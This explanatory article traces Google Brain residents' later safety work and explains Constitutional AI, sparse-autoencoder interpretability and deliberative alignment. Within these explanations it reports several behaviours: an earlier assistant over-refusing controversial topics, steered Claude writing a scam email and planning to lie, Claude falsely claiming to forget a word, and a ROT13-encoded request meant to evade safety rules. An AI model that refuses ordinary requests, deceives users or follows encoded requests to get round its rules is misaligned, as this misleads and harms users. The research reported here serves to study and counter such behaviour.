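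Joe Antognini, who was in the 2017 class, said residents usually converted to a regular research or engineering job at Google, stayed for a second year, or left to do a doctorate. Antognini instead left for another company, and recalled being the only member of the class to do so.

If that is right, at most one of the 35 or so residents in the 2017 class went straight to OpenAI, and none went to Anthropic, which did not exist yet. But this is one person's recollection of one class. Antognini may not have known where everyone went, or may have left out OpenAI when thinking of "companies" because it was still a non-profit in 2018. The recollection also covers only the end of the residency. A resident who stayed at Google in 2018 could have joined OpenAI a year or two later.

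Residents who went on to a doctorate delayed choosing an employer for several years. Melody Guan had planned a doctorate in statistics, but the residency led her to enrol in computer science at Stanford instead. A five-year doctorate begun in autumn 2017 would have ended in 2022, when Anthropic was a year old and OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT. These residents were therefore looking for jobs as the two companies were becoming major employers.

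By November 2019 Google was describing a wider range of destinations. Meckley, who managed the programme, wrote that participants had gone on to doctoral programmes, academia, non-profits and industry, and that many had become full-time Google researchers. Meckley didn't give numbers or name employers. OpenAI, which had added its commercial arm that year, could have been counted under either non-profits or industry.

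### How conversion worked

Antognini distinguished Google's official position on converting residents to full-time employees from what residents unofficially expected. Accepted papers mattered, so residents had to pay attention to conference deadlines.

Residents who arrived in June or July had little time to get a paper accepted before their year ended. ICLR took submissions in the autumn and ICML in the winter, and both announced their decisions before the next summer. NIPS took submissions in May but announced its decisions in September, after the twelve months were over. According to Metz and Liu, NIPS was still reviewing some of the first class's papers when that class finished.

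Benjamin Eysenbach and Gamaleldin Elsayed were both in the 2017 class. Eysenbach's work on robots that learn to undo their actions went to ICLR 2018, so he and his colleagues had to submit it within about four months of his arrival. Elsayed's experiment on adversarial examples for people was accepted at NIPS 2018, after his residency year had ended. Residents who wanted a paper accepted by the end of the year therefore had good reason to choose a project they could finish quickly or join one already under way.

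A second year relieved some of this pressure. From the 2020 class onwards, Google also let residents extend the twelve-month programme to as many as eighteen months. Meckley described the change as a way to improve residents' experience and outcomes and did not mention conferences, but with six more months, a resident who started in the summer would still have been in the programme when NIPS announced its decisions in September.

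Residents could also use an outside offer as leverage when they wanted to convert, so some of those who stayed may have had offers elsewhere. The small number of departures is therefore not good evidence that other companies had no interest in residents.

Colin Raffel had planned to take a postdoctoral post after his doctorate, and he still meant to take one after the residency. He wanted further guidance from a senior researcher and the chance to mentor others, and a postdoctoral post seemed to offer both. He stayed at Brain as a research scientist instead.

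Raffel reasoned that most machine learning researchers would want a laboratory where they could choose their own problems, work among clever people, share results freely and have practically unlimited resources, and that Brain offered all of these. Another resident, Sam, had just written a paper on chemistry and asked which other machine learning laboratories would have let him. Raffel would also have new residents and interns to mentor. As far as he could tell, his duties would be the same as a postdoctoral researcher's, apart from not teaching formal courses.

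The new job also moved Raffel closer to safety research. His main residency projects had been about sequences such as speech and text, but as a staff member he joined Ian Goodfellow's group, where he expected to spend much of his time on the security of machine learning and on adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs designed to fool it. Other former residents who work on safety may also have turned to it only after the residency.

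### A larger programme under a new name

Google renamed the Brain Residency the Google AI Residency in the summer or early autumn of 2017. In July, Metz and Liu were still inviting people to apply to the "Brain Residency". Google opened applications for the 2018 class on 2 October, and by 6 October Opportunity Desk's *Google AI Residency Program 2018 for Leaders in STEM Fields* (2017) was advertising the program under its new name. The change is easy to misdate to 2018 because that year's class was the first to apply under the new name.

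Google changed the programme as well as its name. According to its page for applicants, the 2018 class could choose between Brain, the Machine Perception team (which worked on images, video and sound) and Google AI's New York office. Residents could also collaborate with other parts of the company, including its cloud business and X, the laboratory for experimental projects at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mountain View remained the main site, but some residents could work in New York, Montreal, Toronto or Cambridge, Massachusetts.

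The 2018 class arrived that June and was the first to join teams across Google's offices worldwide, Google reported in October. A year later, Meckley gave a total of nearly 100 residents, which may refer to either the class that had just finished or the one that had just begun. Google never published a separate figure for the 2018 class.

As the programme grew, knowing that someone was a former resident revealed less about their training. Everyone in the 2016 class had worked at Brain's headquarters, among researchers studying adversarial examples and interpretability. A later resident might have spent the year on translation, fonts or medical data in an office where nobody studied either subject. By the end of 2019, Google was advertising specialised residencies in health, one in London and one in Palo Alto, California. The growth produced more residents who might later work on safety, but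 a smaller share of them would have trained alongside Brain's specialists.

### How Brain looked to people who wanted safety work

Someone who wanted a safety job in 2018 had more obvious places to apply than Google Brain. Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Brain, set out the options that November in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide for software engineers who wanted to move into machine learning with a focus on safety. She wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

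OpenAI had a safety team that was hiring engineers for alignment and interpretability. DeepMind, then separate from Brain, had a Technical AGI Safety team and another team working on robustness and verification, which means proving mathematically that a network will stay within certain limits. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Google AI had no "AI Safety" team, Olsson wrote, but it did research on robustness, security, interpretability and learning from human feedback.

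Olsson put residencies at the very end of the guide. Olsson first advised people who could not yet get a safety role to look for a job that would give them relevant experience and move into safety later, then suggested a one-year fellowship or residency at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber or Microsoft. So even a Brain employee who cared about safety treated the residency as a fallback, and as one of several similar programmes.

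The guide's intended readers partly explain this. Olsson assumed they could already program well enough to pass a Google software engineering interview. She estimated that after learning the basics of machine learning, they would need at least 200 hours of practice building and debugging its algorithms. That is five weeks of full-time work, compared with a year in the residency. But Google had admitted people such as Guan, who had never done any serious programming. Someone like that would have needed a lot of preparation before following Olsson's advice.

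Daniel Ziegler was the guide's main example. In January 2018 he was a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning, and he wanted to join a safety team. He asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, for advice and followed it, spending about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full-time with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 important papers and wrote their own versions of a handful of the algorithms, spending two to ten days on each.

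They tried every algorithm on very easy tasks before moving to harder ones, such as Atari games. When a program half worked, they looked for the remaining bugs by rereading the code and measuring its behaviour, instead of just adjusting the settings. They kept working on one algorithm until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's published version. Ziegler then interviewed at OpenAI and got a job on the safety team. He had never been a resident anywhere and had dropped out of a doctorate at Stanford.

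*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a long interview with Ziegler and Olsson, also shows how their work differed. Ziegler divided the safety problem into giving a system the right objective and getting the system to pursue it robustly, which includes resisting adversarial examples and avoiding harm while learning. OpenAI's safety team was interested in both parts but concentrated on the first.

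The team's best-known method at the time dealt with goals that are hard to write down. The team wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, but a formula that rewards a good backflip is surprisingly difficult to write. So they repeatedly showed a person two short clips of the robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, the system had learned what the person wanted and could train the robot to do it. By late 2018, Ziegler's team was trying to apply the idea to language. The method later became a standard part of post-training.

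Brain's residents had mostly worked on the other half of Ziegler's division, which covers systems that go wrong even when their objective is reasonable. Elsayed studied adversarial images, Eysenbach worked on cautious robots, and Jie Ren developed a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A former resident with that experience could have contributed to OpenAI's safety team, but would have had to learn the team's central method there or elsewhere.

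Olsson worked on robustness in Goodfellow's team. She thought it very unlikely that anyone would defeat a real system by slightly changing every pixel of a picture. But such adversarial examples showed that networks were not learning the concepts people hoped they would, and she considered them a useful toy problem for developing better theory. She also said that groups using the phrase "AI safety" were doing completely different things, from decision theory to reinforcement learning, and needed different skills.

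That helps explain why Olsson was more encouraging about Brain in a forum comment that linked to the guide. She described a growing number of fairly junior researchers who worked on robustness, interpretability or learning from human preferences and cared about the long-term risks of AI, but were not on a designated safety team. She concluded that someone who could get a job anywhere in Brain or DeepMind could probably find a suitable mentor and work towards safety research from there.

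Residents could do the same, at least if they already knew what they wanted. Sara Hooker told Google that she had joined the 2017 class to work on the transparency, security and privacy of algorithms. Julius Adebayo arrived that year with similar interests and found co-authors at Brain for his tests of saliency maps. But a resident had to begin looking for mentors within weeks of arriving and had only a year to work with them, while Olsson was writing about people with jobs, who could take longer.

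### Well-known Brain people who were not residents

Several people who worked at Brain around this time, or are often associated with it, later became prominent in safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. They are easily mistaken for former residents.

Chris Olah taught the residents' introductory course as a member of Brain's regular staff, though he is the person most likely to be mistaken for a former resident. OpenAI hired him in 2018, and he later co-founded Anthropic. In her forum comment, Olsson told people planning careers in safety that Olah's move was important news because OpenAI would now make interpretability a major research subject. Many of them had previously thought that OpenAI worked mainly on reinforcement learning.

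OpenAI hired Ludwig Schubert, who had collaborated with Olah, at about the same time. Schubert's position at Google is unconfirmed.

Olsson had moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to Google, where she was a research software engineer at Brain. She had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience with a master's degree before working as a software engineer at OpenAI. She told Wiblin and Harris that the move to Google let her use a different set of skills.

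Dario Amodei was working on safety before he could have learned about it from the residency. He and Olah are listed first on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out in June 2016, the month the first residents started. Amodei, Tom Brown and others wrote the paper on learning from human preferences, and both men later helped found Anthropic. Their posts at Google are unconfirmed, so neither can count as evidence for what the residency achieved.

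Counting these five people would make the residency look like a much more important source of safety researchers. Olah and Olsson certainly should not be counted, and the other three should be counted only if a reliable record shows that they were residents.

### When Google stopped taking applicants

In the last known call, in November 2019, Meckley invited applications for the 2020 class, the programme's fifth. *Awesome AI Residency Programs* (dangkhoasdc, 2018), a GitHub list that its owner updated until 2025, gives the deadline as 19 December 2019. The list has entries for Google's residency in 2018, 2019 and 2020 but none for later years, although it includes programmes at Facebook, Apple and IBM for 2021. A volunteer's list could easily miss a call, so this is only weak evidence that Google made no more.

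Google's annual reviews of its research fit the same dates. *Looking Back at 2019, and Forward to 2020 and Beyond* lists the residency with fellowships for doctoral students and grants to professors as part of the company's support for research outside Google. The equivalent passage in *Looking Back at 2020, and Forward to 2021* covers the fellowships, the grants and a mentoring programme for undergraduates that was about to grow from 37 students to hundreds, but doesn't mention the residency.

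The programme was still running in June 2021. Reuters' *Google drops engineering residency after protests over 'inequities'*, published that month, mentions that Google continued to run an 18-month programme for AI researchers. The length matches the new maximum Meckley had announced for the 2020 class. Google told Reuters it had no updates on its other residencies.

Google probably admitted its final class in 2020 and never opened applications for another. A resident who started in the summer or autumn of 2020 and stayed the full eighteen months would have left between the end of 2021 and the spring of 2022. Google appears not to have announced or explained the programme's end.

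The Reuters headline concerns a different programme, Google's Engineering Residency ("Eng Res"), so the reason it gives does not apply here. Since 2014, Eng Res had given new graduates a year of training and work on different teams, with the chance of a permanent job as a software engineer. It was not a research programme. In June 2020 employees complained to management that these residents, who came mainly from underrepresented groups, got the lowest pay for their level, a smaller bonus and no shares. One of Reuters' sources said more than 500 current and former residents signed the accompanying letter.

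A year later Google told former members that it would replace the scheme with one that offered permanent employment from the start. According to the employees' presentation, nearly all the engineering residents had converted to regular jobs. Google published no conversion rate for the Brain Residency, and the engineering figure is not a reliable substitute because the two programmes selected different people for different work.

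Google DeepMind still trains newcomers to AI research through its *Student Researcher Program*, which offers paid placements of 12 to 24 weeks to people enrolled in a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree. Google DeepMind does not present the program as a successor to the residency, and the enrollment requirement would have excluded early residents such as Raffel, Hooker and Ishaan Gulrajani, who were no longer students when they joined.

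OpenAI and Anthropic were also recruiting newcomers directly. OpenAI had fellowships in 2018, a scholars' programme soon after, and a residency by 2022. dangkhoasdc also lists an opening at Anthropic in 2022 and a safety fellowship there by 2025. By the time the last Google residents were finishing, a beginner who wanted to work on safety at either company no longer needed to start at Google.

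## Former residents at Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

The former residents known to have worked at Anthropic all did something else between the residency and Anthropic, usually a regular job at Google. Their work at Anthropic varied. One was on the alignment team, for example, while another works on making language models cheaper to run, which is not safety research.

| Former resident | Before Anthropic | Time at Anthropic | Main work there |
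|---|---|---|---|
| Azalia Mirhoseini | Google Brain researcher | Some time between 2021 and 2023 | Capabilities and reliability of language models |
| Stanislav Fort | Research intern at DeepMind | There in 2022; exact dates unconfirmed | Claude and alignment research |
| Daniel Freeman (residency unconfirmed) | Google software engineer | From late 2023 | Interpretability |
| Jacob Austin | Google DeepMind research engineer | From about the end of 2025 | Cheaper training and serving of models |

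### Azalia Mirhoseini

As a member of the 2016 class, Mirhoseini worked on making neural networks larger and more efficient. In an ordinary network every part works on every input, so a bigger network costs more to run. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, instead built a layer from many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that picks a few of them for each input. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

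y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gating network gives it. Most weights are zero, and the computer skips those experts. In one set of tests, the model used four experts for each input, regardless of how many it had. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. With 4,096 experts, the model's perplexity was 24% lower than that of ordinary models needing about the same computation.

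The gating network tended to keep choosing the same few experts. Those experts then got more training, which made the gating network favour them even more. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use to stop this.

Mirhoseini's other paper from the residency dealt with large networks that have to run on several chips. Engineers usually decided by hand which chip should run which part. In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017) trained a network to propose arrangements, ran each one on real chips and used the running time as the reward signal. On three test networks, training was up to 20% faster with the resulting arrangements than with those of human experts.

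Mirhoseini stayed at Brain and co-founded a team that applied machine learning to computer systems and chip design. The team's best-known system could plan a chip's layout in under six hours, and Google used it for its own AI chips. None of this was safety research, but it gave Mirhoseini several years of experience with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic also uses to train Claude.

Mirhoseini was an early employee at Anthropic, according to a speaker biography from the RAISE Summit, a technology conference. Her start date is unconfirmed, but Anthropic was founded in 2021, so she must have joined at least three and a half years after her residency ended. Stanford, where she is now an assistant professor, describes her work at Anthropic as advancing "the capabilities and reliability of large language models". Improving capabilities is not usually safety work. Work on reliability is more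 ambiguous, because predictable behavior makes a model both safer and a better product.

The best evidence that Mirhoseini did safety research is her name on two Anthropic papers from 2022. One introduced Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to avoid harmful answers. The other was about scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to judge. The Scaling Intelligence Lab, which Mirhoseini runs at Stanford, includes the Constitutional AI paper in its list *Our Publications*.

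Mirhoseini had left Anthropic by autumn 2023, when she was teaching at Stanford. According to a newer Stanford biography, she also worked at Google DeepMind and has co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI improve itself by designing the chips it runs on. Self-improving AI is one of safety researchers' biggest worries, and neither Stanford biography presents her as a safety specialist.

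### Stanislav Fort

The case for counting Fort as a safety researcher is much stronger. He says he started and led five projects as an AI resident at Google Brain, and later worked on Claude and did research on Anthropic's Alignment team. His residency class is unconfirmed.

Between those two jobs Fort was a research intern at DeepMind, where he studied, among other things, how well models handle inputs unlike their training data. Jie Ren and other residents had studied the same problem using bacterial DNA. Fort therefore came to Anthropic with experience in robustness, the area of safety research in which Brain's residents had been most active.

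Fort is an author of at least six Anthropic papers from 2022 and 2023. One each covers Constitutional AI, scalable oversight, training an assistant with human feedback, and red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. The other two are about interpretability. Mirhoseini is not an author of four of the six, so Fort may have arrived first.

Fort did not stay long either. He later led the language model team at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and then joined Google DeepMind to work on subjects including safety, security and interpretability. Google thus rehired both former residents who helped write the Constitutional AI paper.

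### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic first trained its assistants with a version of the method OpenAI had used for the simulated backflip. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers instead of clips, and a second model, called a preference model, learned to predict their choices. Its scores served as the assistant's reward.

The method used tens of thousands of human judgements, too many for anyone to read through and make sense of as a whole. The crowdworkers also tended to reward evasive answers to harmful questions, so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

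In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements about harm with what they called a constitution, a short list of principles written as instructions in ordinary English. A model used the principles to correct its own answers and later to choose between pairs of answers. People still judged which answers were helpful.

The first step is critique and revision. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will usually go along with a harmful request. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends VeryEasyHack, an app the researchers made up. The system then instructs the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.

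Next, the system prompts the model to rewrite its answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against breaking into the neighbour's wifi and warns of possible legal trouble. Finally, the system discards the critique and pairs the original question with the new answer, as though the model had answered that way from the start.

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of revision for each of 182,831 prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. Each round used one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and many of the principles were quite similar. Using more principles did not make the revised answers less harmful, but the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied.

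Most of the improvement came in the first revision. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model gave practical advice, then suggested food banks in its first revision. By the fourth round it was criticising its answer as too frank about the law for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. Large models revised about as well without critiques, but Bai and colleagues kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

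The second step is ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers took a model that had so far learned only to predict text and trained it on the revised answers. They mixed in helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts to keep it useful.

In the third step, an AI model takes over the crowdworkers' job of comparing answers. The newly trained assistant writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then gets a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them. One of these asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The system records how strongly the feedback model prefers each answer:

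label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

For instance, if the feedback model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.2, the labels are 0.75 and 0.25. These graded labels worked much better than recording only the winner, probably because the feedback model's confidence was a fairly good guide to how often it was right.

Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before it chose. This improved its choices but pushed the probability it assigned to each one close to 100%. They therefore kept the probabilities used as labels between 40% and 60%, because without that limit the final assistant gave more extreme answers.

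The last step is reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a preference model on the AI model's judgements about harm and 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness. The assistant then wrote answers and the preference model's scores served as its reward, as before.

### How well it worked

Crowdworkers judged the models in more than 18,000 comparisons, writing the user's side of the conversations themselves as they went. The table ranks the four main types of model by how harmless their answers were.

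| Model | Source of training on harm | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, all steps | The model's own revisions, then AI preference labels | Highest |
| Earlier assistant | Crowdworkers' preferences | Second |
| Constitutional AI, first two steps only | The model's own revisions | Third |
| Helpful-only assistant | None | Lowest |

The fully trained model was also less harmful than the earlier assistant at the same level of helpfulness. It was almost never evasive and usually explained why it objected to a request.

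However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the earlier assistant, because it lost points for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. The crowdworkers who produced its training data had picked the less harmful answer, which was often an evasive one. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

Too much reinforcement learning made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurances, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful prompts. This is a mild version of the problem with the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

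Bai and colleagues also warned that anyone who can train a model to follow good principles can use the same method with bad ones. They added that if developers no longer need people to read and compare thousands of answers, they may release a model that nobody has watched closely enough to notice its faults.

Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution. The original principles were a rough list for research purposes, and in January 2026 the company published a far longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Other developers now commonly use one part of the method, which is having AI models produce preference labels.

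Neither former resident seems to have been central to inventing Constitutional AI. The paper's statement of contributions credits Jared Kaplan with developing the main ideas in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath, and Bai with most of the experiments. It also credits Fort and ten other colleagues with conversations that helped to develop the ideas. Mirhoseini appears only in the list of 51 authors. That list includes the people who ran Anthropic's computing cluster, so authorship alone is weak evidence that someone worked on the method.

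### Daniel Freeman and the features inside Claude

Daniel Freeman's work at Anthropic is easier to confirm than his residency. His page on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, lists a physics doctorate from Berkeley, several jobs at Google from January 2018 to October 2023, including AI resident and software engineer, and a move to Anthropic in November 2023. Such pages can contain mistakes, so his residency remains unconfirmed.

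By May 2024 Freeman was at Anthropic and had co-written a major interpretability paper. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) looked for recognisable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Its contribution statement lists Freeman as one of eight people who found the features most relevant to safety.

As Claude processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. One explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept is a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap.

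Templeton and colleagues tried to separate these patterns using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a small number of parts. Each part is called a feature, and the rebuilt activations x̂ are a weighted sum of the features' patterns:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In this formula dᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. It learns the patterns by minimising two kinds of cost at once:

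cost = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first part grows as the rebuilt activations differ more from the real ones, *x*. The second grows with the total activity of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to use few of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations from the first two features at strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7, or from the third feature alone at a strength of 5. Both are exact, but training favours the second option because it has less total activity.

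Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The activations rebuilt by the autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original ones. But about 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

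The most famous feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages. It also responds when Claude receives a photograph of the bridge, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. Another feature responds to many kinds of mistakes in code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

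A feature could respond to a concept without affecting Claude's behaviour. To test for this, the researchers set a feature to an artificially high or low value and let the rest of the network run as usual. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning up the code feature made Claude report an error in a program that had none.

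Changing a feature and observing the effect gives better evidence than the saliency maps Julius Adebayo tested as a resident, because it shows whether the model uses the feature.

The features Freeman and his colleagues found included ones for deception, power-seeking, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. Claude normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but turning up the scam feature made it write one. With a secrecy feature turned up, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Jack Lindsey led these steering experiments, and Freeman is credited with helping to find the features.

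In another experiment, a user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, though a model of this type cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers turned it up, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget things. Turning up a feature for honesty also produced a truthful answer.

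Claude has learned from many stories about people who betray each other, and it needs some way to represent betrayal to understand them, so having a feature for deception does not mean that Claude is deceptive. Templeton and colleagues thought it was more useful to ask when such a feature becomes active, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions about safety from these early results.

They also could not tell how many features they had missed, but thought they were probably short by orders of magnitude. Finding all of them with the same method would have taken more computing power than training Claude. They suggested that they might reduce the computation by building autoencoders out of experts, only some of which run on each input, as in the networks Mirhoseini had helped develop during her residency.

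Researchers still disagree about how useful the method is. In 2025 Anthropic extended it to trace how features influence one another as Claude produces an answer, and began using features to examine new models before release. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and made them a lower priority. Researchers can use such features to help form or test ideas about a model, but cannot yet use them to guarantee that it is safe.

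### Jacob Austin and the cost of running models

Jacob Austin is a former resident who now works at Anthropic, but not on safety. His Google Research page describes him as an AI resident on the Brain team who studied how language models write computer programs. The papers listed there begin in 2021, so he was probably in the 2020 class.

Austin then stayed at Google for several years. He helped train and run the PaLM and Gemini language models, through Gemini 3, and led work on their coding abilities. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, so Austin probably moved to Anthropic around then or later.

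Austin's research is about making language models cheaper to train and to run for users. He believes the most important advances now come from engineering whole systems well, not from inventing new algorithms. Cheaper models could let safety researchers run more experiments, but they help everyone else at the company just as much, so his work counts as safety research only if the term covers everything Anthropic does.

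However, some of Austin's earlier research contributed to safety work at Anthropic well before he joined. In 2021 he and several colleagues, including Augustus Odena from the 2016 class, published a paper about "scratchpads". They had a language model write out the intermediate steps of a calculation before giving its answer.

Bai and colleagues cited the paper as one source for the idea of having their feedback model reason before comparing two answers. Templeton and colleagues used a scratchpad in the secrecy experiment, which let them see Claude planning to lie. Because Google had allowed Austin and his colleagues to publish this work, Anthropic could benefit from it without hiring him.

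### Policy work

No former Brain resident is known to have worked on policy at Anthropic. The closest case may be Logan Graham, who worked on biosecurity and technology strategy in government and has since led Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests whether the company's models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

Graham was also an AI resident, but at Alphabet's laboratory X, from April 2019 to January 2020. Google's own residents could collaborate with X, but his position does not look like part of their programme, because his job started in spring, lasted about nine months and was partly consulting. For some of that time, he was also a research scientist at Babylon Health, a London company.

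## Former residents at OpenAI, 2018 to 2026

Melody Guan, from the 2016 class, is the clearest case of a former Brain resident doing safety research at OpenAI. She was first author of the 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, a way of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Jason Wei, a resident from a later class, was a co-author, but at OpenAI he worked mainly on improving models' reasoning. The record is less complete for other people associated with both Google Brain and OpenAI.

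| Person | Brain Residency | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Melody Guan | 2016 class | Deliberative alignment; monitoring models' reasoning |
| Jason Wei | October 2020 to December 2021 | Reasoning models; co-author on deliberative alignment |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Samuel Schoenholz | 2016 class | Unconfirmed, but usually associated with post-training |
| Ofir Nachum | 2016 class | Unconfirmed |
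| Christopher Choquette-Choo | Unconfirmed | Alignment team |
| Alex Beutel | None listed; regular Google staff | Leading safety research |

### Melody Guan

Guan seems to have cared about the effects of AI before learning how to build it. *Melody Guan*, an undated biography from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, describes a Harvard student of chemistry, physics and statistics who was interested in the ethics and social impact of AI. Guan also chaired Harvard Effective Altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI risk a priority. The biography probably dates from before the residency, since Guan was still at Harvard.

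The residency gave Guan a technical start. Guan's projects covered computer vision, language, reinforcement learning and theory, according to the comment that Metz and Liu published. None of these is a safety subject, but deliberative alignment relies on language models and reinforcement learning.

Guan credited the residency with the switch to a computer science doctorate at Stanford, so the residency's influence is unusually well documented, though indirect. The paper came seven years after the residency ended, and Guan's time at Stanford probably contributed more to the research skills behind it. The date Guan joined OpenAI is unconfirmed.

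### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI designed the method for reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It released the first, o1, in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier chatbots still complied with malicious requests and refused harmless ones partly because they began answering immediately.

Another reason was that the chatbots had never learned the safety rules directly. They had to infer them from many labelled examples, as a new employee might work out a company's rules from a pile of approved and rejected letters. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) added in *Deliberative Alignment* that labelling would get harder as models improved, because fewer people would be qualified to do it.

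The researchers started with a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. They collected prompts and sorted them by type of risk. For each prompt, they put the relevant human-written safety rules into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model then wrote a chain of thought, which could refer to the rules, and an answer.

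A second model, the judge, also had the rules. It scored each piece of reasoning and each answer, and the researchers kept only the good ones. They then deleted the rules from the examples and trained the first model on what was left. If *x* is the user's prompt, *s* the rules, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the answer, the two stages are:

writing the examples: draw (*c*, *y*) from G_base(*c*, *y* | *s*, *x*)

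training on them: minimise −log G(*c*, *y* | *x*)

The rules *s* appear in the first line but not in the second. During training, the model has to produce reasoning that cites rules missing from its input, so it has to learn their content. Researchers call this context distillation. The trained model can then recall the relevant rules without being given them when a user asks something risky.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the judge, which still has the rules, scores the answers. Those scores are part of the reward. Guan and colleagues tested the stages separately and found that the supervised training gave the model a strong starting point and the reinforcement learning refined its reasoning. Nobody had to write or label the training answers, so people could spend their time evaluating the finished model.

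The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* fairly summarizes deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought, but the difference matters. Both methods remove the written principles before training. Anthropic's original method kept only the revised answers, while deliberative alignment also keeps the reasoning that connects the rules to the answer, and the model goes through similar reasoning each time it handles a difficult request.

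### A request in code

OpenAI's example is a message in ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "What" becomes "Jung". In the message, the user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot find the owner. The user also tells the model to reply in plain text and not to print the decoded message.

In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message letter by letter and then checks the request against the rules. It reasons that running such a site might be legal, but that hiding from the police suggests a crime, and the rules forbid helping people break the law. It also concludes that the user probably encoded the message to get around the rules, and it refuses in one sentence.

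A model trained on labelled examples might have learned to associate refusals with certain words or phrasings, none of which appear in the coded text. o1 decoded the message first, so it could apply the rule to what the user wanted. Working out the meaning first should also help with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

### Results on harmful and harmless requests

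OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. In the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a chain of thought. An automated grader checked whether each model avoided unsafe answers to harmful requests and whether it answered harmless ones.

| Test | Desired result | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | No unsafe answer | 99% | 100% |
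| Harder harmful requests | No unsafe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from a public collection | No unsafe answer | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | Answers the question | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with pictures | No unsafe answer | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with pictures | Answers the request | 48% | 96% |

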